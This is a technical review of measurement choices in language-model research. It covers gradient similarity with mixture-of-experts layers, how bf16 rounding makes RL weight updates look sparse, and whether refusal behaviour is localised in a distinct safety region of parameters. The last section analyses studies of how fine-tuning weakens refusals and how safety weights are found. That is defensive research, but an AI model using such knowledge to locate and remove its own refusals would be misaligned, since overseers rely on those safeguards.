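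The input embeddings could raise either contrast. The loss covers only the answer but depends on the whole prompt, so every question word that affects the answer has a gradient. Questions from one benchmark share vocabulary such as "how many" or the keywords of a programming language, and questions in one format share option labels and instructions. Shared words can also lower the similarity. Yeh and colleagues found a gradient similarity of −0.12 for the word "not" in two sentences with opposite labels.

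The cosine decomposition shows how large these effects would have to be to reverse the finding. Suppose the two tables account for a share w of the weight in the full cosine. Outside the tables, the cosine is 0.4 for a shared format and 0 for a shared task. For task to overtake format in the full cosine, the shared-task cosine within the tables would have to exceed the shared-format cosine there by more than 0.4(1 − w)/w.

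| Tables' share of the weight | Lead that task would need within the tables |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 74% | 0.14 |

A lead of 1.6 is close to impossible, since cosines range only from −1 to 1. The tables could reach a share like 74% if the unembedding's gradients were ten times as large as any other layer's, as Li and colleagues found when training a small model. But the unembedding, which favours format, would then dominate. A reversal therefore seems unlikely.

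The claim that a shared task produces no alignment at all is less certain. If the embedding tables had a weight of 10% and the cosine within them were 0.25, a shared task would produce an overall cosine of 0.025, which is outside the range that Kim and colleagues treat as zero. That range would need remeasuring too, because any two English prompts share common words. The calculation would take little compute, since measuring all 35 datasets took about one GPU-hour for a model with 7 billion parameters. In models with separate input and output tables, adding them back one at a time would also show which one was responsible for any alignment.

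### Experts that no token reaches

An expert that the router does not select has a gradient of exactly zero because changing its weights would not change the layer's output. *Router Drift Control* (2026) writes the gradient for expert j's weights, from one token, as

g_j J_jᵀ δ if the router selects expert j, and 0 otherwise

where g_j is the weight that the router gives the expert, J_j contains the derivatives of the expert's output with respect to its own weights, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for a whole example adds up these terms over its tokens, so a single token that reaches an expert can be enough to make its gradient nonzero.

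Suppose two examples' gradients each have norm 3 in the shared weights, which every token uses, and their cosine there is 0.6. In the expert weights, each gradient has norm 4, but the two examples use entirely different experts. The shared weights contribute 3 × 3 × 0.6 = 5.4 to the dot product and the experts contribute 0. Each full gradient has norm √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 5.4/25 = 0.216 with the experts included and 0.6 without them.

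Disjoint experts can lower a positive cosine but can't make it negative, and the dot product stays at 5.4. They can, though, change which of two pairs looks more similar. Suppose a second pair has the same norms as the first and its two gradients involve the same experts, with a cosine of 0.4 in the shared weights and 0.3 in the experts.

| Pair | Dot product, shared weights | Dot product, experts | Cosine without experts | Cosine with experts |
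|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different experts | 5.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| Same experts | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.336 |

The first pair is more similar than the second when the experts are left out, but including them reverses the order. The order also reverses by the dot product, which is 8.4 for the second pair and 5.4 for the first when the experts are included.

Kim and colleagues' correction for noise would undo the dilution caused by routing that varies from example to example, but not the dilution caused by routing that differs between datasets. Suppose that in the shared weights the average cosine is 0.3 between two datasets and 0.6 within each, so the corrected cosine is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Now add experts that account for 64% of every gradient's squared norm, as in the example above. If no two examples use the same experts, even within a dataset, both averages shrink by the same factor, to 0.108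 and 0.216, and the corrected cosine remains 0.5. But if examples within a dataset use the same experts, the two datasets share none, and the average cosine within each dataset is also 0.6 in the expert weights, then the overall average within datasets stays at 0.6 and the corrected cosine falls to 0.108/0.6 = 0.18.

### How separate the experts are in practice

Two texts that use entirely different experts are an extreme case, especially if the texts are long. If a layer with 128 experts sent each token to four of them at random, a 20-token text would leave about 53% of the experts unused, and a 100-token text only about 4%. Real routers don't choose at random, so texts on different subjects can continue to use different experts over more tokens than they would under random routing.

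Zheng and colleagues compared the experts that each language used most in Qwen3-30B-A3B, measuring overlap as the number of experts on both languages' lists divided by the number on either. Bengali's overlap with English was 0.12 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.05 in the late layers. Russian's was 0.41, 0.43 and 0.17. Including the experts would probably reduce the gradient cosine with English more for Bengali than for Russian, and more in the late layers than in the middle. The lists cover only the most-used experts, so languages with low overlap may still have gradients in the same experts.

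Models also differ in how much their use of experts changes with the subject. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, scored five models on material such as maths, law, medicine and code. Their isolation score is 1 minus the average cosine between one subject's pattern of expert use and those of the others, so it is 0 for identical use and 1 for no overlap. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.64 in three Qwen3 models and from 0.22 to 0.40 in DeepSeek-R1. If a gradient comparison that included the experts found subjects less similar in Qwen3 than in DeepSeek-R1, routing alone might explain the difference.

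### Similar gradients in different experts

Two experts can also learn similar things from different texts. In *SD-MoE*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of different experts in the model Qwen1.5-MoE. They split each expert's gradient matrix into directions, ordered by how much of the matrix each direction accounts for. The top 1% of directions were very similar for all pairs of experts, even though the router had sent the experts different tokens. The remaining 99% were much less similar.

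Their explanation follows from the form of the gradient, a sum of terms δxᵀ. The inputs x share a few strong directions whatever the text, so these directions appear in every expert's gradient. The similarity measure uses the best-aligned directions from each group, so it gives an upper limit on how alike the groups are.

This experiment compares experts, whereas attribution compares examples. An ordinary dot product between two examples' gradients does not measure the similarity that Huang and colleagues found, because it multiplies each weight's derivative only by the derivative of the same weight. If two examples produced identical gradient matrices in two different experts, those matrices would still contribute zero to the dot product.

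An analyst could avoid this by adding up the gradients of all the experts in a layer before comparing examples. In the earlier pair with different experts, if each example uses a single expert and the two gradient matrices have a cosine of 0.5 when compared entry by entry, the experts now contribute 4 × 4 × 0.5 = 8 to the dot product. The overall cosine is then 13.4/25 = 0.536, compared with 0.216 when the experts stay separate. Adding the gradients treats the experts as if they shared their weights, so the result does not predict the effect of a real training step. It may suit a claim that two texts produce similar changes, regardless of where in the layer those changes happen.

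The findings also make it hard to guess whether experts would favour format or task. Huang and colleagues found that the directions experts share in their trained weights responded strongly to shuffling the words of a text, which they interpret as a sign of syntax. The less similar directions may contain more of each expert's specialised content. Leaving out the experts would remove both kinds of direction. None of Kim and colleagues' eight models has experts, so their result does not show whether experts would favour format or task.

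### Scoring experts by use or by gradient

Researchers can estimate which experts matter by counting how often the router selects each one or by using a gradient. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, used both methods on ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. Mixtral has 256 experts, eight in each of its 32 layers. The activation score is an expert's share of the selections in its layer. The gradient score is the average absolute gradient of the router weights for that expert.

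| Result | Activation score | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts that account for 80% of the total, harmless prompts | 176 | 94 |
| Experts that account for 80% of the total, harmful prompts | 174 | 92 |
| Where the scores are most concentrated | Layers 8–15 | Final layers |
| Experts in the top ten for both groups of prompts | 3 | 8 |

The two groups of prompts seem to rely on mostly different top experts when experts are ranked by activation, but on nearly the same ones when they are ranked by gradient. Part of this contrast comes from scaling. Activation scores add up to 1 in every layer, but gradient scores do not, and they are much larger near the end of the network. All eight experts shared by the gradient lists are in the last four layers, which contain only 32 experts. Two random lists of ten from those 32 would share about three, compared with 0.4 for lists from all 256. Eight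 is still well above chance, but scaling the gradients within each layer would give a fairer comparison.

The gradient score also leaves out each expert's own weights, which number about 176 million. It uses only the 4,096 router weights that determine when the model selects the expert. According to the formula in *Router Drift Control*, the router's gradient for a selected expert depends on how that expert's effect on the loss differs from the weighted average for all the selected experts. The score therefore measures how much the routing decision matters rather than how much the expert contributes, so an expert that the router selects constantly can score near zero if the other selected expert would do equally well.

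Whether an entry in the router's gradient is zero can depend on the training method. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes the usual approach, which passes gradients only through the selected experts, and an alternative in which gradients reach the routing weights of all experts. An expert that the router never selected would have no gradient score under the first method but could have one under the second.

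### Comparisons with and without experts

Published studies comparing the same examples' gradients with and without experts are hard to find, and there may be none. The closest work is about whether an analysis should keep the choice of experts fixed. A gradient describes how a small change to the weights would affect the loss if every token kept its current experts. A real change could send some tokens to other experts, and the gradient does not include the resulting jump in the loss.

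*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that such jumps can affect attribution error. It used integrated gradients, which explains an output by adding up gradients as the input moves from a neutral starting point to the real one. The contributions should add up to the total change in the output. On 60 questions to a mixture-of-experts model, the error in this sum was smaller when the experts stayed fixed along the path than when the router chose again at each step. In pilot runs on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, fixing the experts also changed the error substantially but did not bring it close to zero.

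*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) kept the weights fixed, replaced some of the selected experts and compared the predicted effects with the model's actual responses. Replacing an expert in one layer can change which experts the routers in later layers select. Correcting for this made the predictions more accurate and could change which combinations of experts ranked as most important. An analyst who includes the experts therefore still has to decide whether to account for changes in their selection.

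## Whether reinforcement learning changes few weights or nearly all

Researchers who compare a model's weights before and after training have to decide how large a change must be to count and which copy of the weights to compare. For reinforcement learning, these two decisions can move the measured share of changed weights from under 1% to over 99%.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model writes answers, a grader or checking program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RL often follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate written examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed, which they summarise as RL updating about 5% to 30%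 of a model's parameters. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They studied seven algorithms, including methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and which some researchers would not call RL.

### The trained subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. They also report stricter tolerances in an appendix:

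| Model | Algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B Base | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

At the strictest tolerance, RL had changed between 12% and 50% of the weights in the 12 models checked. Which model has more unchanged weights also depends on the tolerance. The SimPO model has far more than the GRPO model at the looser tolerance, but fewer at the stricter one.

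They then tested whether training only the weights that had changed would work as well as training all of them. After a full training run, they noted which weights had changed, then retrained the starting model on the same data with the gradient of every other weight set to zero. With DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9% on five tests, compared with 40.3% for the fully trained one. With PRIME, an RL algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps, the restricted model scored 72.2% on a maths test, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained one.

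Mukherjee and colleagues add that the restricted and full runs ended at nearly the same weights. Within the usual tolerance, 94.0% of weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. But much of this agreement follows from the design, because the weights outside the subnetwork keep their starting values in both models. If these runs left as many weights unchanged as the published DPO and PRIME models did (81.4% and 77.0%), only about two thirds of the subnetwork's weights matched for DPO and three fifths for PRIME.

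All the weights matched at a tolerance of 0.0001, but that is weak evidence. The peak learning rate was 0.0000005, so a weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move that far. The starting model might have passed the same test, and the paper does not give a figure for it.

### How rounding hides an update

The public checkpoints store their weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format with seven mantissa bits. These allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so neighbouring values differ by about 0.4% to 0.8% of the weight's size. The usual 32-bit format has 23 mantissa bits, so its spacing is 65,536 times finer.

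Training software usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights in the optimiser, applies each update to that copy, and rounds the result to bf16 to run the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that an update has to exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to change its bf16 value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. RL often uses a learning rate of 0.000001, and Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so a single step is usually too small to change the weight's bf16 value.

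The exact threshold depends on where the weight lies between two powers of two. The bf16 value closest to 0.02 is 0.0200195 and the next one up is 0.0201416. The rounded copy therefore changes once the master copy has moved by half that gap, or about 0.00006. If every step is 0.000001 and goes in the same direction, this takes 62 steps:

| Steps | 32-bit master copy | bf16 copy rounded from the master | bf16 weight with no master copy |
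|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 |
| 1 | 0.0200205 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 |
| 60 | 0.0200795 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 |
| 62 | 0.0200815 | 0.0201416 | 0.0200195 |

The master copy accumulates small updates until their sum is large enough to change the rounded weight. Without a master copy, rounding erases each small update, so the weight stays at its starting value.

Most weights in a language model are large enough for this to matter. In five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Miahi and Belilovsky found median weight sizes of 0.010 to 0.018. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a typical step is visible only in weights smaller than about 0.0008, and 95% to 98% of the weights were larger. Learning rates above about 0.000005 made their RL runs unstable, so developers cannot easily avoid the effect by taking bigger steps.

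### An exact test of the stored weights

The spacing between bf16 values grows with a weight's size, so a fixed tolerance treats small and large weights differently. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, which moves it past more than a hundred bf16 values. A tolerance of 0.00001 still counts it as unchanged. They instead call a weight unchanged if its old and new values differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Two different bf16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so this test amounts to checking whether the stored bits are identical.

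By this test, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Two of the RL models also appear in Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, who kept the fixed tolerance:

| Model | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, exact test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |

RL changed most of DeepCoder's weights by one rule and fewer than a third by the other. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a fixed tolerance can count differences that bf16 cannot represent, but this can't happen when both checkpoints are already in bf16. For such checkpoints the tolerance can only hide real changes, so the exact test is the better option, and the choice is what Del Giudice and Gangestad call a Type N decision.

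RL leaves more weights unchanged than SFT under both rules, though not for every pair of models. The closest comparison in Zhu and colleagues is between SFT and RL versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model, which perform similarly at maths. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RL left 68.3%. But Wu and colleagues list one SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and one RL model, trained from a different starting point, with 46.5%.

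The training data may matter more than the algorithm. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised training on correct answers the model had written, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. In another model, DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only 7.7% unchanged. Removing two common restraints on RL, gradient clipping and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, made little difference (68.8% unchanged without them and 69.8% with them). Several of these comparisons use public checkpoints, so the learning rates may also differ. Different learning rates are a serious alternative explanation, because RL tends to use lower rates than SFT, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the rate.

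### One synchronisation and a whole run

Large RL systems often train the model on one set of machines and generate its answers on another. The training machines periodically send their current bf16 weights to the others, a step called synchronisation. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the bf16 and 32-bit weights before and after each synchronisation while training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Across five RL setups, 0.60% to 0.70% of the bf16 weights changed each time, while 99.4% to 99.7% of the 32-bit weights did.

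They also measured the share of changed weights in two other formats during one of these setups, GRPO:

| Number format | Weights that changed per synchronisation |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.07% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| 16-bit with 10 mantissa bits (FP16) | 2.43% |
| 32-bit | 99.46% |

The share of weights that change rises with the precision of the number format, even though the training is the same. A 32-bit number can change by less than one ten-millionth of its size, so the "dense" update in the last row shows that nearly every weight changed, but not that any of them changed much.

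These figures cover a much shorter period than the comparisons of finished models:

| Source | Period | Weights compared | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whole run | bf16, fixed tolerance | 4% to 32% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whole run | bf16, exact test | 8% to 64% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | One optimiser step | bf16, exact test | About 1% |
| Hu and colleagues | One synchronisation | bf16, exact test | 0.6% to 0.7% |
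| Hu and colleagues | One synchronisation | 32-bit, exact test | 99.4% to 99.7% |

Multiplying the share of weights changed in one step by the number of steps overstates the share changed over a whole run, because many of the same weights change repeatedly. By the tenth synchronisation in Hu and colleagues' GRPO run, around three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed at an earlier one. Some weights also return to their starting value. Zhu and colleagues examined an RL-trained model from the same Qwen3-30B-A3B family and found that only 8.3% of its weights differed from their starting values.

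Accounting for the master copy also corrects an early explanation of the finding. From 21 checkpoints of a PRIME run, Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that about 70% of the parameters were untouched throughout training, while a smaller group received gradients that cancelled out. Miahi and Belilovsky measured the gradients directly in their own runs and found that about 99% were nonzero at every step. So a bf16 value that never changes is poor evidence that training left the weight untouched.

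### Where the visible changes fall

RL does not seem to concentrate its changes in a few layers. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar share of changed weights in nearly every layer and matrix of the two models they examined closely. Wu and colleagues, who included the vocabulary tables, found that RL seldom changed the embedding table or the output layer, whereas SFT changed the output layer substantially. Hu and colleagues found that 98% of the expert matrices had at least one changed weight at every one of ten successive synchronisations.

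The normalisation weights are the main exception, since almost none of them changed. Rounding may be enough to explain this, because these weights are large. They are often close to 1, and the first bf16 value above 1 is 1.0078. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 1 would need about 3,900 steps in the same direction to get halfway to that value.

Rounding also complicates the evidence that different RL runs change the same weights. For each pair of runs, Mukherjee and colleagues calculated what share of one run's changed weights the other run had changed too:

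| What differed between the runs | Overlap, as a share of each run's changes | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% and 60.6% | 36.7% and 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% |

The chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change. But small weights cross a rounding boundary more easily, and two runs from the same model start with the same small weights. The runs would therefore overlap somewhat more than chance even if they had nothing else in common. A better baseline would use random weights similar in size to those that changed.

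Zhu and colleagues also found more overlap than chance, and they offer evidence that the size of the weights does not fully explain which ones change. The changes form stripes along the rows or columns of a matrix. They also tend to avoid "principal" weights, which are the largest entries in a simplified version of the matrix that keeps only its strongest directions. Zhu and colleagues also scrambled the attention weights in two layers without altering what the layers compute. The overlap with an unscrambled run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates. However, scrambling also moves the small weights to new positions, so the overlap would drop in the same way if the rounding explanation were correct.

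Two runs that change the same weights may still change them differently. Wu and colleagues compared the updates of two RL models layer by layer, at two model sizes, and found cosine similarities close to zero in nearly every layer.

Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the updates are nearly full-rank, at 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum, meaning that the changes to a matrix point in almost as many independent directions as its size allows. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows why such figures are hard to interpret, using updates from supervised fine-tuning and further training on text. Counting every direction at least 1% as strong as the strongest gives 97% of the maximum rank for a fine-tuning update to a small Qwen model and 99.6% for pure noise. With a 10% cutoff, the figures are 79% and 96%. Rounding scatters small jumps across a matrix, which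 could raise the rank much as noise does.

### Whether the hidden updates matter

Researchers cannot safely ignore the master copy, because the updates that bf16 hides can have a large effect on behaviour. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) ran a model on 64 logic puzzles before and after a single RL step. With 32-bit weights, its accuracy rose from 17% to 84%. With weights rounded to bf16, it was still 19% after three steps. Each hidden change is tiny, but there are more than a billion of them, and together they can change what the model does.

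During a longer run on Qwen3-1.7B, the bf16 model lagged the 32-bit master copy by 50 to 150 steps, but in some cases the master copy scored 12 to 50 percentage points lower than the bf16 version. The two copies can therefore behave like different models, and a researcher who loads the 32-bit checkpoint may be studying one that generated none of the training answers.

A weight may also stay unchanged because rounding erased its updates. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, studied supervised fine-tuning of models that control robots. Several popular recipes for these models keep no 32-bit master copy of the weights, so small updates are permanently lost to rounding. Adding a master copy raised one model's success rate from 89.0% to 97.7% at the default learning rate, and from 5.1% to 80.9% at a rate ten times lower, so the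 model needed many of the lost updates to perform well. Researchers can't tell from a bf16 checkpoint alone whether its developers kept a master copy.

These results are compatible with the trained subnetwork's good performance. Mukherjee and colleagues blocked every update outside the subnetwork, but weights inside it could still accumulate small steps until they became visible, which no weight can do without a master copy.

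### Which findings depend on the copy

Updates to the stored bf16 weights are sparse, and for some purposes these are the right weights to count. Both Hu and colleagues and Miahi and Belilovsky send only the changed values at each synchronisation, which reproduces the trainer's bf16 weights exactly. But claims about which weights training adjusts should be based on the master copy, where the updates are dense. The estimate that RL changes 5% to 30% of parameters applies only to the bf16 copy, and it depends on the tolerance and the models.

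RL and SFT still differ in how far they move the weights. The share of 32-bit weights that change would probably be close to 100% after either kind of training, so it could not distinguish the two. Zhu and colleagues also measured how far training rotates the strongest directions of each weight matrix and how much it changes their strengths. Both changes were small after RL and much larger after SFT. These measures depend on the size of the changes rather than their number, so it should matter much less which copy of the weights is measured.

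The result for the trained subnetwork also holds, because it rests on test scores obtained with the other weights frozen, which do not depend on a tolerance. But it does not show that RL needs those particular weights. Zhu and colleagues chose about 70% of a model's weights before any RL, favouring small and non-principal ones, and training only these nearly matched full training. Training only the principal half of the weights worked worst. They also cite a report that rank-1 LoRA adapters can match full RL training, even though LoRA freezes every original weight.

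## Whether a model has a distinct set of safety parameters

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, a process called safety alignment. Many researchers think a small, identifiable part of the aligned model, called a safety region, is responsible for this behaviour. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this region made up about 3% of the weights in two Llama-2 chat models. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) puts it at less than 1% of parameters and bases its method on the assumption that a few neurons control safety.

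Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the new training data is harmless. If developers knew which weights were responsible for refusals, they could freeze those weights during fine-tuning or monitor them for changes. But they need a region that stays the same regardless of the data used to find it. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) identified regions using ten datasets and found that they overlapped only partly.

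### How researchers find a safety region

Most methods score each weight, neuron or layer by its importance when the model responds to harmful requests, then select a top share, such as the highest 1%. Two common scores, SNIP and Wanda, come from research on shrinking models. SNIP uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss depends on a weight. Wanda multiplies the weight's size by the typical size of its input.

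A weight can score highly without being specific to safety, because refusing a request also involves interpreting it and writing a grammatical reply. Wei and colleagues therefore scored the weights on ordinary instructions as well, and removed those that scored highest on those instructions from the safety region. The remaining weights should matter for safety but not much for ordinary tasks.

Li and colleagues propose three requirements for a safety region. Changing the region should change how the model handles harmful requests (reliability) but leave other abilities alone (locality). Different safety datasets should also lead to the same region (convergent identifiability). Earlier papers had tested the first two requirements to some extent, but not the third.

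### Ten datasets, ten regions

Li and colleagues applied four published methods to models with 2 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families. They ran each method on ten datasets of harmful questions covering many kinds of harm. One dataset came from the source used in the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection.

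They measured agreement with intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of weights found in every region divided by the number found in at least one. Identical regions have an IoU of 1, and two regions of 100 weights with 60 in common have an IoU of 60/140, or 0.43.

| Method | Unit | Examples per dataset | IoU of ten regions | IoU after subtracting the ordinary-task region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
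| SNIP | Single weights | 128 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 128 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of a matrix | 200 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA adapter weights | 2,000 | 0.39–0.45, but 0.01 on Mistral | 0.08–0.09, but 0.001 on Mistral |
| SafeLayer | Consecutive layers | 100, then 731 | No stable result | No stable result |

Apart from the Mistral outlier, the values before subtraction range from 0.28 to 0.72. NLSR trains a new adapter for each dataset, so its scores may also reflect differences between training runs.

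If two regions each contained a random 1% of the weights, they would share 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all the weights and together cover 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199, so their IoU would be about 0.005. The lowest SNIP result for 1% regions was 0.28, more than 50 times as high. The chance level for this result is even lower than 0.005, because a weight must appear in all ten regions to count, and ten random regions would share almost no weights. The overlap is therefore far above chance, but well below the IoU of 1 that identical regions would have.

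The strict definition also makes the disagreement look larger than it is, since one dataset can exclude a weight that the other nine select. SNIP's 1% regions in Llama-2-7B-Chat had an IoU of 0.29. Let U be the share of weights that appear in at least one region. A share of 0.29U then appears in all ten, and each of the remaining 0.71U appears in between one and nine. The ten regions' sizes add up to 10%, so

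10(0.29U) + 0.71U ≤ 10% ≤ 10(0.29U) + 9(0.71U)

This puts U between 1.1% and 2.8% of the weights. The common core, 0.29U, is then between 0.31% and 0.80% of the weights, or 31% to 80% of each region.

### Dataset, top share and subtraction

An analyst looking for a safety region has to choose a dataset, what top share of the weights to include, and whether to exclude weights that matter for ordinary tasks. This table shows how the last two choices affect the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The top share is the same size for ordinary tasks as for safety.

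| Top share | SNIP | SNIP after subtraction | Wanda | Wanda after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 3% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 6% | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

A larger top share raises the IoU, but it also raises the IoU expected by chance for two random subsets, from 0.005 at 1% to 0.031 at 6%. Subtracting the top parameters for ordinary tasks has a bigger effect, and whether to subtract matters more than how much. With a 1% safety region, SNIP's IoU falls from 0.29 to 0.20 after subtracting the top 1%, to 0.18 after 2%, and to 0.17 after 9%.

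The table also shows that Wanda's regions overlap about twice as much as SNIP's before subtraction. This is probably due in part to Wanda's formula, which uses each weight's size. Since that size is the same across datasets, large weights tend to get high scores every time.

The original dataset's effect is clearest for SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time, starting with the original, the IoU after subtraction seemed to settle, and the last dataset lowered it by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order, the original dataset came last and lowered the IoU by 23.7%. The other nine datasets were almost identical in average meaning, so an analyst using only those could have concluded that the region was stable.

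But differences in subject matter explain only part of the disagreement. The final IoU was 0.19, so the nine similar datasets had an IoU of only about 0.25 before the original one was added. Much of the disagreement may be noise from scoring neurons on just 200 questions. Larger samples might give more stable regions, but Li and colleagues kept the original sample sizes.

They also made datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. The regions identified with SNIP and Wanda overlapped more when the datasets were closer in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, although each correlation is based on only ten pairs of datasets. With SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

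In Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, choosing between random samples from one source is a Type E decision, because the options are equivalent. Subtraction is Type N, because it changes the question from which weights matter for safety to which matter only for safety. The size of the top share is harder to justify either way, because the scores have no clear cutoff for where a region ends.

### What the regions have in common

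Subtraction lowers the IoU only if it removes a larger share of the common core than of the other weights. The size of the fall therefore gives a minimum for how much of the core also belongs to the ordinary-task region. If the IoU falls from J to K, that minimum is

(J − K) / (J(1 − K))

For SNIP's fall from 0.29 to 0.18, this is 0.11/(0.29 × 0.82), or 46%.

| Method and model | IoU before | IoU after | Minimum share of the core in the ordinary-task region |
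|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.29 | 0.18 | 46% |
| Wanda, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.57 | 0.27 | 72% |
| SafeNeuron, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 0.16 | 88% |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 | 86% |

The SNIP and Wanda rows use the top 1% of parameters for safety and the top 2% for ordinary tasks. So for three of the four methods, most of the parameters identified consistently across the datasets are also important for ordinary tasks.

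The rest of the core may not be specific to safety either. SNIP's datasets all pair harmful questions with short refusals, and Kim and colleagues found that a shared answer format can make gradients similar even when the tasks differ. A useful control would be a set of harmless questions that the model also declines in a sentence, perhaps because it lacks the information to answer. Li and colleagues used only one ordinary-task dataset, so their results do not show whether regions for ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, would be any more stable. Low overlap may be a general weakness of such methods, since circuits found under different settings also overlap little.

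### The case for partial localisation

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that some parts of a model may matter much more for refusals than others, yet have no sharp boundary and also serve other purposes.

SafeLayer first compares the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless questions, layer by layer. With all ten datasets, the vectors began to separate in the same middle layers. The method then looks for the exact boundaries of the safety layers by measuring how often the model wrongly refuses harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process. These boundaries depended on the data, and for Llama-3 the candidates for the last safety layer were 13, 16 and 28. Li and colleagues also could not reproduce the original refusal counts, whose evaluation code was unavailable.

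Causal evidence also comes from *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compared models before and after safety training and ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations had changed. Copying the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of the total, from the safety-trained model into the model from before that training recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance on a safety measure. Copying the activations of random neurons from the same layers had no such effect. Five training runs with different seeds gave lists of top neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

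However, the safety training in that study could only rescale MLP neurons, so its effect had to appear there. About 15,000 of the neurons also mattered for helpfulness, which again suggests that safety is not separate from other abilities.

The best recent evidence for stable neurons comes from Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*. They trained a simple classifier on MLP activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then selected the neurons with unusually large positive weights. Across ten models, the neuron sets selected using two different datasets of harmful prompts had an average IoU of 0.90. Changing only the classifier's random seed gave 0.77. Oddly, the seed mattered more than the data, and changing both would probably lower the agreement further. The dataset comparison also used only two datasets, with the same harmless prompts, so 0.90 is not comparable with an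 IoU over ten regions.

Behrouzi and colleagues then trained only the selected neurons to refuse harmful requests. On prompts designed to get around refusals, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, about the same as after training every weight (1.0%). This shows that training a small set of neurons is enough to improve safety, but not that safety depended on those neurons beforehand. The comparison did not include an equally small set of random neurons, and other sets might have worked too, as with the subnetworks in reinforcement learning.

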